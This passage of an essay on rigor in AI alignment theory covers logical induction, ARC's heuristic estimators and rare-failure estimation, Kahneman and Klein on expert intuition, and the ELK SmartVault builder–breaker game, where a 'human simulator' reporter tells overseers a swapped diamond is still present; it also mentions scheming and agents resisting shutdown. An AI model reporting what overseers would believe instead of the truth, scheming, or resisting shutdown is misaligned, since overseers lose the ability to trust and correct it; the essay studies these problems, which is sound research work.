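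Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploiting the market. Exactly, a trader $T$ exploits the prices $P$ if the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(P)\Big) \;:\; n\ge 1,\ W \text{ consistent with } D_n \Big\}$$

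has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i(P)$ is the trader's transaction on day $i$, and $D_n$ is the list of theorems published by day $n$. Each $W$ labels every statement true or false without contradicting that list, and the number in the set is the trader's net worth if those labels are right. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

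Under this definition, a trader can profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is. Someone who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents spends $5. Once "A or B" is proved, every remaining labeling makes at least one of them true, so her shares are worth at least $10. To prevent this, the prices of related statements have to be consistent with each other.

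Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. The main idea is that for any single trader, we can find prices at which it doesn't trade. This requires the trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. For example, a trader might buy the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. That trader would trade at every price. But if its orders have to change continuously, there must be a price between buying and selling at which it does neither.

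The program then goes through a list of all the efficient traders and merges their orders into those of one "supertrader", adding more traders each day. It limits how much each can lose, so that one trader's losses can't cancel another's winnings. Every day it sets prices at which the supertrader can gain almost nothing. If any trader could exploit the market, the supertrader could too, so none of them can.

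The paper lists 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their program to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten of the other properties follow as theorems. For example, the price of a statement must eventually settle. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.

The reasoner also learns patterns before it has proofs of them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Anyone can prove it for a particular input by running the program, which might take centuries. The reasoner still learns to assign a probability near 1, by about day $n$, to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them,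 Hardy could reasonably believe the next one.

Some of the 17 properties conflict. We might want a reasoner to become certain of any true claim of the form "for every number, …" as it sees more instances, but no computable method can do this and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

Unlike the coherence arguments, this paper includes a proof about exploitation. Its introduction repeats the idea that von Neumann and Morgenstern supported expected utility by ruling out sure losses, but the theorems don't depend on that idea.

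The program's designers call it "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and doesn't choose which questions to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The designers also prove that the market still satisfies the criterion if you replace the prices on any finite number of days, so the prices for the first million days could be nonsense. The criterion therefore doesn't determine how confident anyone should be about the twin prime conjecture today, or how much Zhang's theorem should have changed that confidence.

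### Recognizing a reason

Christiano, Neyman and Xu, all then at ARC, point out another limitation in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). If someone showed the twin-prime calculation to a logical inductor (a reasoner that satisfies the criterion), it would not immediately raise its probability for the conjecture. It would learn to trust such calculations only after many had given accurate predictions. Christiano and colleagues want a program that recognizes why the calculation is convincing.

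They get their basic rule from Terence Tao, who wrote in a 2012 blog post that if we see no obvious reason for two events to be strongly correlated, we should expect them to behave as if they were independent. Neyman notes in his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), that Tao used this rule to argue heuristically for the ABC conjecture. Tao's argument can give mathematicians a reason to believe the conjecture whatever they think of Mochizuki's claimed proof. Neyman finds that heuristic arguments are common in several fields but that hardly anyone has tried to formalize their rules.

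A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. Until it receives a valid proof, it gives no indication of whether the statement is true. Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator, which takes an exactly defined quantity $X$ and any number of arguments $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, and always outputs a best guess, $\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}(X,\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$. New arguments can change the guess. For twin primes, the estimator should start by treating the primality of $x$ and $x+2$ as independent, then revise its estimate when given the argument that $x+2$ is odd whenever $x$ is an odd prime.

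It's easy to write a bad estimator. For example, one could accept only proofs that a quantity $X$ lies between two limits and then guess the midpoint. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Then $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ are each 0 or 1 too, so the guess for each is 1/2. These guesses add up to 2, but exactly one of the four products equals 1, so their sum must be 1. Guessing 1/4 for each would be sensible.

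Christiano and colleagues want an estimator with six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and scaling a quantity scales its estimate.
- If there is a proof that $X$ can't be negative, some corresponding argument keeps its estimate of $X$ from being negative.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change them either.
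- If nothing in the arguments connects $X$ and $Y$, its estimate of $XY$ is the product of its estimates of $X$ and $Y$.

They knew of no estimator with all six, though they didn't prove that one is impossible. The fourth and sixth properties are also still informal, because they need exact definitions of when an argument is irrelevant or fails to connect two quantities.

They had to give up a seventh property, that a valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each 1 or −1, and we know nothing else about them, so we estimate their sum as 0. Then someone proves that $A = 1$, and we raise the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the new estimate is further from it than the old one. Someone who wants to mislead us could search for valid arguments that do this. A writer can mislead readers of alignment arguments in the same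 way, by choosing which true considerations to mention.

The estimation problem is hard even for small logic circuits. In one of their examples, a circuit has three input bits and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1. Treating the gates as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%, but the true answer is 25%, because two gates share an input. Their best general method tracks whichever correlations are specified in an argument, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

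*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a paper by ARC researchers, adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it estimates 8,000 twin primes but also estimates that its answer will be 8,200 after it considers the next argument, its answer should already be 8,200. Its errors also shouldn't be correlated with its other estimates, since it could use the correlation to correct the errors. The researchers found it hard to determine whether a given estimator meets these requirements, and they showed barriers to building an accurate one for two estimation problems.

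### When a coincidence needs an explanation

The presumption of independence is useful only if most surprising departures from it have reasons that someone could find. The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks they do. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but if 3 made up 11% of them, Gowers would expect a reason, even if nobody could turn it into a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble $3n$ bits in a way that can always be undone. ARC considers circuits in which no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. Suppose $n = 10$. There are $2^{20}$ inputs that end in ten zeros, about a million. If a circuit scrambled them at random, each output would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect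 about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly 1 in $10^{445}$. In general it is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

Some circuits do have this property, but for a reason. A circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that a fast program can check such reasons. For every circuit with the property, the program would accept some reasonably short explanation, but for 99% of random circuits it would accept no explanation.

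The checker can make some mistakes. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that none exists. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP.

ARC reached this statement by revising earlier ones. The first version was about ordinary circuits that always output 1, but a checker could satisfy it without an explanation by trying a few random inputs. Like Lakatos's pupils, the researchers changed the definition after seeing how it failed, and they say they would change it again if someone found another loophole. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, proves that with one extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

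ARC's Jacob Hilton hopes to decide which coincidences need a reason by using the complexity of a statement "rather than mathematical taste". Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of happening, we should expect about ten to happen, and none of those ten needs a reason. A coincidence becomes suspicious when it is so unlikely that we wouldn't expect even one like it among all the possibilities that can be described in as many bits.

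ARC thinks the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't settle the conjecture, even if it is true, because they can't rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. If so, people would have to use heuristic reasoning to judge a conjecture about heuristic reasoning. If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks can be explained the way it hopes, and change direction.

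### Estimating rare failures

The Alignment Research Center has described its approach as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings) with formal verification (proving that software behaves as intended). The center hopes to estimate how often a large network would do something catastrophic, though it doesn't expect to prove much about the network.

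Estimating a network's failure rate by running it on random inputs and counting the failures works badly when failures are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a chance of $10^{-18}$, and we would need about $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this by counting. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate the chance of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

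ARC hopes to do this for structure far too complicated for people to understand. Its central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let $M(c,x)$ be the network's output, where $c$ and $x$ are two parts of the input. For each network there should be an explanation $\pi$, no larger than roughly the network itself, from which an estimator $G$ can work out the average output over $x$. It should take about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network and be at least as accurate as averaging that many random runs:

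$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G-\mathbb{E}_x M(c,x))^2\big]\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M(c,x)\big].$$

An earlier version had no $c$, so the explanation could contain the answer. Now the estimator has to answer a random question that the explanation's author couldn't know in advance.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure rather than generalizing from samples. ARC has no formal definition of this word, so its central principle is still partly informal. ARC aims only to match sampling in the worst case, but expects the same methods to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

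So far ARC has had the most success with random problems. By the end of 2025 it had a method that competes with sampling for estimating how much of a sphere lies on a specified side of each of several randomly chosen planes, and it had extended the method to some random logic problems. For random neural networks, ARC's method passes means, correlations and similar statistics from one layer to the next. To match ten million samples on a network 1,000 units wide, it tracks correlations between pairs of units but not triples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a method of this kind is substantially more efficient than sampling for untrained MLPs, which are simple layered networks, both in theory and in experiments.

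The Alignment Research Center also started a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports that the first phase had closed by 18 August 2026.

Trained networks are harder. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier experiments on small language models, in which methods that use the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. But the best of these methods still relied on sampling, because it searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrected its estimate for having searched.

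The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the matching sampling principle has produced many concrete problems, and that progress on them has clarified the larger plan. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the concern that a limited explanation of why a network performs well may leave out scheming, because scheming makes no difference to performance in training. Random networks can't be used to test this concern. Someone who had returned to ARC commented that it had much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting, answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.

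### How much of a mathematician's judgment is this?

Number theorists fail Tao's test on twin primes because they can't turn the argument into a proof, but they aren't reasoning like beginners. Maynard describes a second argument, in which the number of twin primes is written as an integral and only the part expected to matter most is calculated. This gives the same main term, including the factor of 1.32. Nobody knows how to show that the rest of the integral is small, which would finish the proof. Experts can say exactly which step is missing, while a student who had guessed 6,250 couldn't. Tao's ideal of matching every heuristic argument with a rigorous one is too strict for problems like this, and probably for much of alignment. It seems fairer to ask whether a writer can identify the unproved step and say what evidence would count against it.

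Heuristic estimators are meant to capture the part of a mathematician's judgment that comes from having a reason, while logical induction captures the part that comes from a track record. Christiano and colleagues sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guessed that they could find a convincing argument from independence for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. They also admit that mathematicians have other heuristic evidence. People may believe a theorem because it holds in every case they have tried, or doubt one because it contains 3.14158, which looks like a mistake for π.

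A trained mathematician uses both kinds of judgment together. In one of ARC's examples, an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that the estimator tries. ARC thinks a mechanistic estimator should count those hundred cases and otherwise keep its estimate of 0, which gives an average of about $10^{-28}$ for 100-bit inputs. It would not estimate that the output is usually 1 until someone supplied an explanation for that. A mathematician would immediately suspect that the original explanation had left something out and would look for it.

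Estimators also take arguments as input, so a person or another program has to find them. In one version of ARC's plan, a program would build the argument while the network trains, using roughly as much compute as the training itself. The argument could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. Engineers might then have a reliable estimate of how often a network fails, but still lack the understanding that Thurston considered the purpose of proofs.

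## Is forum reasoning pre-rigorous or post-rigorous, and how can a reader tell?

Style is a poor guide to whether forum reasoning is pre-rigorous or post-rigorous, since experts often write loosely and beginners can copy their vocabulary. An expert on prime numbers and a beginner might both write that twin primes never run out because primes turn up more or less at random. Similarly, someone on an alignment forum who writes that a capable agent will resist being switched off may be summarizing a theorem whose assumptions she knows well, or repeating another post.

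Four tests can help a reader tell pre-rigorous from post-rigorous reasoning. Three follow from Tao's account of the stages, and the fourth comes from psychology. Combining them and applying them to alignment is an inference.

### Four tests

Tao's test is whether the author can supply an exact version of the argument when asked. The alignment researchers Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) hold themselves to this standard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They leave most of their arguments informal but hold that "it should always be possible to get more precise if needed". They compare themselves to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalize it. If one of their vague arguments couldn't be made precise, they would conclude that they had trusted their intuitions too far. In alignment, the author's definitions must also be adequate.

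Tao's remarks on errors suggest testing whether the main conclusion still holds once the mistakes are fixed. The reader should also check whether the repaired claim still supports the larger argument, because an author can narrow a claim after every counterexample until it's true but too weak to do so.

Tao ties the post-rigorous stage to a particular field, so it also matters whether the author's rigorous training was in the subject being discussed. For example, a probabilist might open a post with a theorem about probability and end with a forecast of what AI companies will build, but be an expert only on the theorem.

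The remaining test is whether people in the field have had feedback that could train their intuition. Tao doesn't need to ask this about mathematics, where a counterexample or a failed proof tends to expose a wrong guess.

### When does experience produce good intuition?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had nearly opposite views of expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive mistakes, beginning with his own. In the Israeli army he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

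In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein mostly agree about expert intuition, though they had expected to disagree. They adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in a situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory. Such intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

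Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasters fail it too. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts' forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

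Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. An early twentieth-century physician often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

Kahneman and Klein agree that an expert's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether she is right. They also think most expertise is "fractionated", meaning that professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and neither she nor her clients can easily tell where her skill ends.

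Kahneman and Klein cite a list that puts mathematics among the occupations in which people develop real expertise, and stockbroking and intelligence analysis among those in which experienced people perform poorly. But mathematical training isn't enough. In one of Kahneman's first studies with Amos Tversky, experienced statisticians, including two who had written textbooks, had to choose sample sizes for experiments without calculating. They chose badly, although they certainly knew the rules. In Tao's terms, they had been through the rigorous stage in statistics, but their statistical intuitions were still wrong.

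An alignment theorist who proves things about idealized agents gets decent feedback on her proofs. If she predicts how systems far more capable than today's will behave, she gets no feedback on those predictions until someone builds such systems. Meanwhile, she quickly learns from forum votes and comments whether readers found her argument convincing. If those readers share her assumptions, this could be a mildly wicked environment, in which she grows more confident without becoming more accurate.

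### Mathematics as a source of intuition

In a forum comment, a mathematician working on other parts of AI safety made perhaps the best case for calling some forum theory post-rigorous. The mathematician described alignment as a series of waves, in which solving each problem only lets us face the next. The current wave is getting language models not to say offensive things. Somewhere beyond the early waves, our present intuitions will probably be of little use. Similarly, when physicists began to study very small scales, they had to rely on abstract mathematics, and in time they gained hard-won new intuitions from it. Agent foundations could give us such intuitions for the later waves.

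If this is right, someone who has spent years working on theorems about ideal agents may have a trained sense of what a highly capable system would do, and she could draw on it in her informal posts. Kosoy and Appel are good candidates, since they have published full proofs for infra-Bayesianism.

However, physicists got their intuitions from experiments as well as mathematics. Quantum mechanics predicted things they could measure, such as the colors of light that hydrogen gives off, and they would have dropped it if the colors had been wrong. A theorist who proves things about ideal agents trains her intuition about ideal agents, but so far she has had little feedback on whether future AI systems will resemble them.

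Another researcher rejected the comment's emphasis on the future, replying that agent foundations is about agents that exist now, including people, animals, markets, large organizations and language models. In this researcher's view, theorists concentrate on ideal agents mainly because the mathematics for realistic ones doesn't exist yet. This would make the feedback problem less severe, because anyone can observe a market. But a theorist can't learn much from watching markets until she has a theory that applies to them.

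### Sketches and unstated assumptions

In another discussion, a critic wrote that LessWrong had endorsed a number of arguments that were basically wrong because they depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AI systems will be rational agents. The critic thought that machine learning researchers see this and conclude that the forum's writers have a beginner's overconfidence. People can argue about "optimization" for a long time, for example, but are unlikely to be clear about it without formal definitions or detailed experiments, because so much depends on the details. Completeness was an unstated assumption of this kind in the coherence arguments.

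The critic expected that technical work could rescue many of the intuitions behind the arguments. One commenter saw nothing wrong with sketching an idea before specifying it, or with a whole forum sketching together, as long as everyone knows that it is a sketch. That seems right as a description of how people, including mathematicians, find ideas. But a reader who follows a link from someone else's post three years later may not know that the idea was a sketch. Jaffe and Quinn had the same worry about theorems that famous people had announced but never proved.

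Another reply was that plenty of good books are clear and well argued without formal definitions, proofs or experiments. Alignment writers may argue this way badly because they have had little practice, often coming from fields where people settle questions by proof or experiment.

### A discipline of its own?

That reply suggests that some of this work is neither pre-rigorous nor post-rigorous, because it isn't mathematics. A philosopher who separates two meanings of "goal" doesn't need to prove a theorem, but she should look for cases where her distinction works badly, answer the best objection she can find, and represent other people's views accurately. Thornley's work on the coherence arguments was largely philosophy of this kind.

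Some theorists ask for both philosophical and mathematical skill. A project description on the website of the MATS training programme says that a participant's fit with the theorist Abram Demski is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". Someone with mathematical depth but no philosophy might struggle to understand which assumptions and theorems are useful, while someone with the opposite background would probably struggle to produce or evaluate proofs.

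The builder–breaker method is a good test of whether alignment has a discipline like this. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use it on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Wentworth's imaginary Alice gave up on.

### One round of the game

In one thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with cameras, sensors and a lot of machinery. An AI inside it contains a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show if a given plan is carried out. The AI searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a plan that hacks the camera or swaps the diamond for a fake can produce a perfect video. The predictor's internal calculations must in some sense represent the hack, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video. Engineers therefore want to train a second component, the reporter,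 to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The builder first proposes that engineers train the reporter on simple situations, where people are sure what happened, and hope it keeps answering honestly in complicated ones.

The breaker then describes a case in which the strategy might fail. Suppose the predictor and people use different Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows and probabilities showing how each variable depends on others. The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space, while people's net has one for where the diamond is, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

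The builder now has to explain what a good reporter would do in this case. The reporter would find the diamond in the predictor's net and translate its location into the human variable. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

The breaker replies that training might instead produce a bad reporter, called the human simulator. The simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

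Suppose the engineers use 1,000 simple videos. People understand all of them, so what a person would believe is also true. Both reporters score 1,000, and the data doesn't favor the honest one, the direct translator. If people mislabel a single video, the human simulator copies their mistake and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 999. Later the AI finds a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. When asked whether the diamond is in the room, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

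The builder can still object that the case is implausible, since no real network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that real systems will be messier, but they want a strategy that works in the worst case. A predictor could reason this way about at least some things, and the strategy has to work when it does, so the breaker wins the round.

In the next round, the builder proposes that a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the videos herself. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, and a viewer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the viewer now loses points. But the breaker can repair the counterexample with a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the human understanding of the world, and so checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well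 in training as the honest one, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

The rules also limit which cases the breaker may use. The model has to understand the question and give a plainly wrong answer that it knows is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years doesn't, because people could reasonably disagree about whether that is theft. This helps avoid the long disputes about definitions that are common in arguments about agents.

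Christiano and colleagues write in a footnote that the method plays a role for them similar to proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones. It is better at showing that a strategy fails than that it works. One good counterexample eliminates a strategy, at least by their worst-case standard, but a strategy may survive only because the breakers lacked imagination. Klein invented a similar exercise for businesses, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it as a way to reduce overconfidence, a more modest purpose than replacing proof.

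### After the report

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new strategies. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000, according to *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then published further counterexamples to the main groups of proposals, including the winners.

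One winner, Sam Marks, proposed to penalize reporters whose answers change abruptly. A robber might hide the theft of a diamond by raising a screen in front of the camera and playing a film of the diamond on it. Over repeated attempts, he takes one second to raise the screen, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. Hardly anything in the room has changed since the ninth attempt, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there".

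ARC's counterexample is that a small change inside the predictor may correspond to a large change in the world. For instance, if the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the record but reverses its meaning. An honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, and the penalty might favor the human simulator.

ARC was surprised by how many entrants arrived at ideas it had already considered. This is some evidence that the method can be taught, since people working separately reached the same ideas. A contestant who later reviewed the report on LessWrong said they got most of its value from seeing the method used.

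Progress on the problem itself has been slower. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In August 2026 Anthropic still listed eliciting latent knowledge among the "hard-to-supervise" alignment tasks, in contrast to failures such as deception, which have public benchmarks. The Alignment Research Center has moved on to the estimation problems of its matching sampling principle.

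Others have studied the question with experiments. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that point to the truth even when the model's answer is false. A simple classifier, called a probe, translates these patterns into something people can read. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, starts from the worry that people can't be sure of recovering knowledge that a model has and they lack. Experiments provide the feedback that the game lacks, but researchers can score a probe only when they know the right answers, and in the hard cases nobody does.

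### Applying the tests

The table applies the four tests to the SmartVault report and to three arguments from earlier sections. The verdicts are rough, and someone who knows the authors' work better might change several of them.

| Argument | Exact version on request? | Repair after errors? | Training in the matter? | Feedback that could train intuition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartVault report | Partly. One example is worked out in detail, but "translation" has no general definition. | Yes for the counterexamples. No strategy has survived. | Partly. Christiano trained in theoretical computer science, but the report also depends on what it means for a network to know something. | Quick on paper, little from real systems. |
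| Coherence arguments | No for the general claim. Exact versions exist for narrower ones. | Only by weakening the claim. | Mostly no. The theorems belong to economics and decision theory. | Little until 2023, then a great deal in comments. |
| Counting argument for scheming | Partly. People can count programs, but nobody knows the real figures. | Partly. Hubinger changed what he was counting, and the conclusion is still open. | Partly. The authors know machine learning, which has no complete theory of generalization. | Good on memorization, poor on scheming. |
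| Natural abstractions | Yes for the theorems, no for several of the main claims. | Yes, with narrower claims. | Partly. Wentworth relied on intuitions from physics for claims about minds. | Little by 2023, when critics noted the lack of major experiments. |

Christiano and colleagues do fairly well on exactness because they admit where their work is imprecise. They have no precise way to specify the functions that a direct translator should apply, or even to explain why such functions should exist. They say they don't need one yet because they can choose cases in which the right answer is clear. When a reader asked about one of the improved counterexamples, one of the researchers acknowledged that a fully precise version would have to specify an inference algorithm and other details.

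None of the four arguments is simply pre-rigorous or post-rigorous. They tend to be strongest in their core mathematics and weakest in the step from there to real AI systems, as Kahneman and Klein's account of fractionated expertise would predict. A reader therefore learns more by testing each claim separately than by deciding whether the author is an expert.

Most of the entries for feedback are poor, and a more careful author could do little to improve them. She can look for consequences of her claim in existing systems, as the people training probes have done, but some claims are only about systems that don't exist.

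### Comments, reviews and a new journal

Forum comments are the main form of quality control, and they can work very well. Thornley corrected his rule in response to one, and few journals would have been as quick. But this only works if a post attracts readers who are able and willing to check it.

People have tried to make this more systematic. LessWrong holds an annual review in which users reassess and vote on posts that are at least a year old, so a post that was popular at first can later lose standing. In 2021 the researchers Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret began reviewing Alignment Forum posts in depth, somewhat as journal referees would, but the practice didn't become routine.

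The most ambitious attempt is the Alignment Journal, which announced its first editors and advisors in September 2026. Kosoy is one of the eight senior editors, and Christiano is on the advisory board. The journal began with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. An earlier post by the journal about its plans called feedback on informally published research "extremely uneven and illegible", and said that only the most popular work tends to get deep expert review. The founders have an obvious interest in saying so, but the history of the coherence and natural abstraction arguments suggests that even popular work isn't always checked promptly.

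The founders want to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 for each review. Under one scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. Payment could attract people with the right training, who have little reason to spend a week on a stranger's forum post. It could also cause disputes over which reviews were excellent, and some government employees couldn't accept the money. In a trial for the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors' replies.

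For each accepted paper, a reviewer will also write a public abstract that describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors who can't accept the reviewer's wording can withdraw the paper. The journal requires authors to state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.

The founders have found it harder to decide what to do about philosophy. A commenter on the first announcement, *an alignment journal coming soon*, asked whether the journal would consider very speculative philosophy. The commenter thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, but conceded that such work would be especially hard for reviewers to judge. Jess Riedel, one of the managing editors, worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal, and wanted to know whether reviewers could meaningfully improve this kind of work.

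The scope published in September is a compromise that includes moral philosophy and admits "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong" alongside theorems and formal frameworks. Editors will reject position essays without review if they lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They also ask for negative results, such as counterexamples to claimed guarantees and attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Thornley's post would probably have met these standards more easily than many of the posts it criticized, and a good round of the builder–breaker game might also qualify.

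Reviewers can ask for exact statements and insist on corrections, and editors can choose reviewers whose training matches the subject. But they can't tell an author whether her intuitions about future AI systems are correct, because they haven't seen those systems either.

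## If machines write the proofs, who still goes through the rigorous stage?

Referees for a journal of alignment theory will have to judge definitions for a long time, but they may soon check fewer proofs by hand. AI systems now prove theorems that no person has worked through, and a computer can check some of those proofs line by line. So people can be certain of a theorem without understanding why it is true, which bothered critics of the four-color proof in Thurston's day. Someone could also publish correct theorems without ever having learned to prove one.

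### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. Mathematicians wanted such programs partly because of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to pack spheres. Tom Hales's proof needed hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of work the referees couldn't certify all of it, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check the proof. Leonardo de Moura developed the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and many mathematicians have since adopted it.

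In Lean, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. We call a number even if it equals $k+k$ for some whole number $k$. For $a+a$ and $b+b$, the proof supplies $a+b$ as the number to double, and Lean checks that $(a+b)+(a+b)$ equals $(a+a)+(b+b)$ by the rules of arithmetic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the file. An author can leave a gap by typing the word "sorry", or add new axioms, so a careful reader looks for both.

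If there are none, there is hardly any doubt that the conclusion follows from the definitions. But Lean can't check that the definitions are the ones the author had in mind. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal can push an account below zero. A programmer records balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and defines the new balance as the old one minus the withdrawal. Lean accepts a one-line proof, because no natural number is negative. However, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 - 5 = 0, and a customer with \$2 can take out \$5 and owe nothing. As with the designer whose provably obedient machine breaks its own microphone, the proof is valid but the definition doesn't match what the bank meant.

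### The October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them the work of a model it hadn't released. OpenAI estimates in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover roughly 6% of those it tried.

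About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than finished papers, and warns that some of the results without Lean proofs may have problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the Lean-checked results first.

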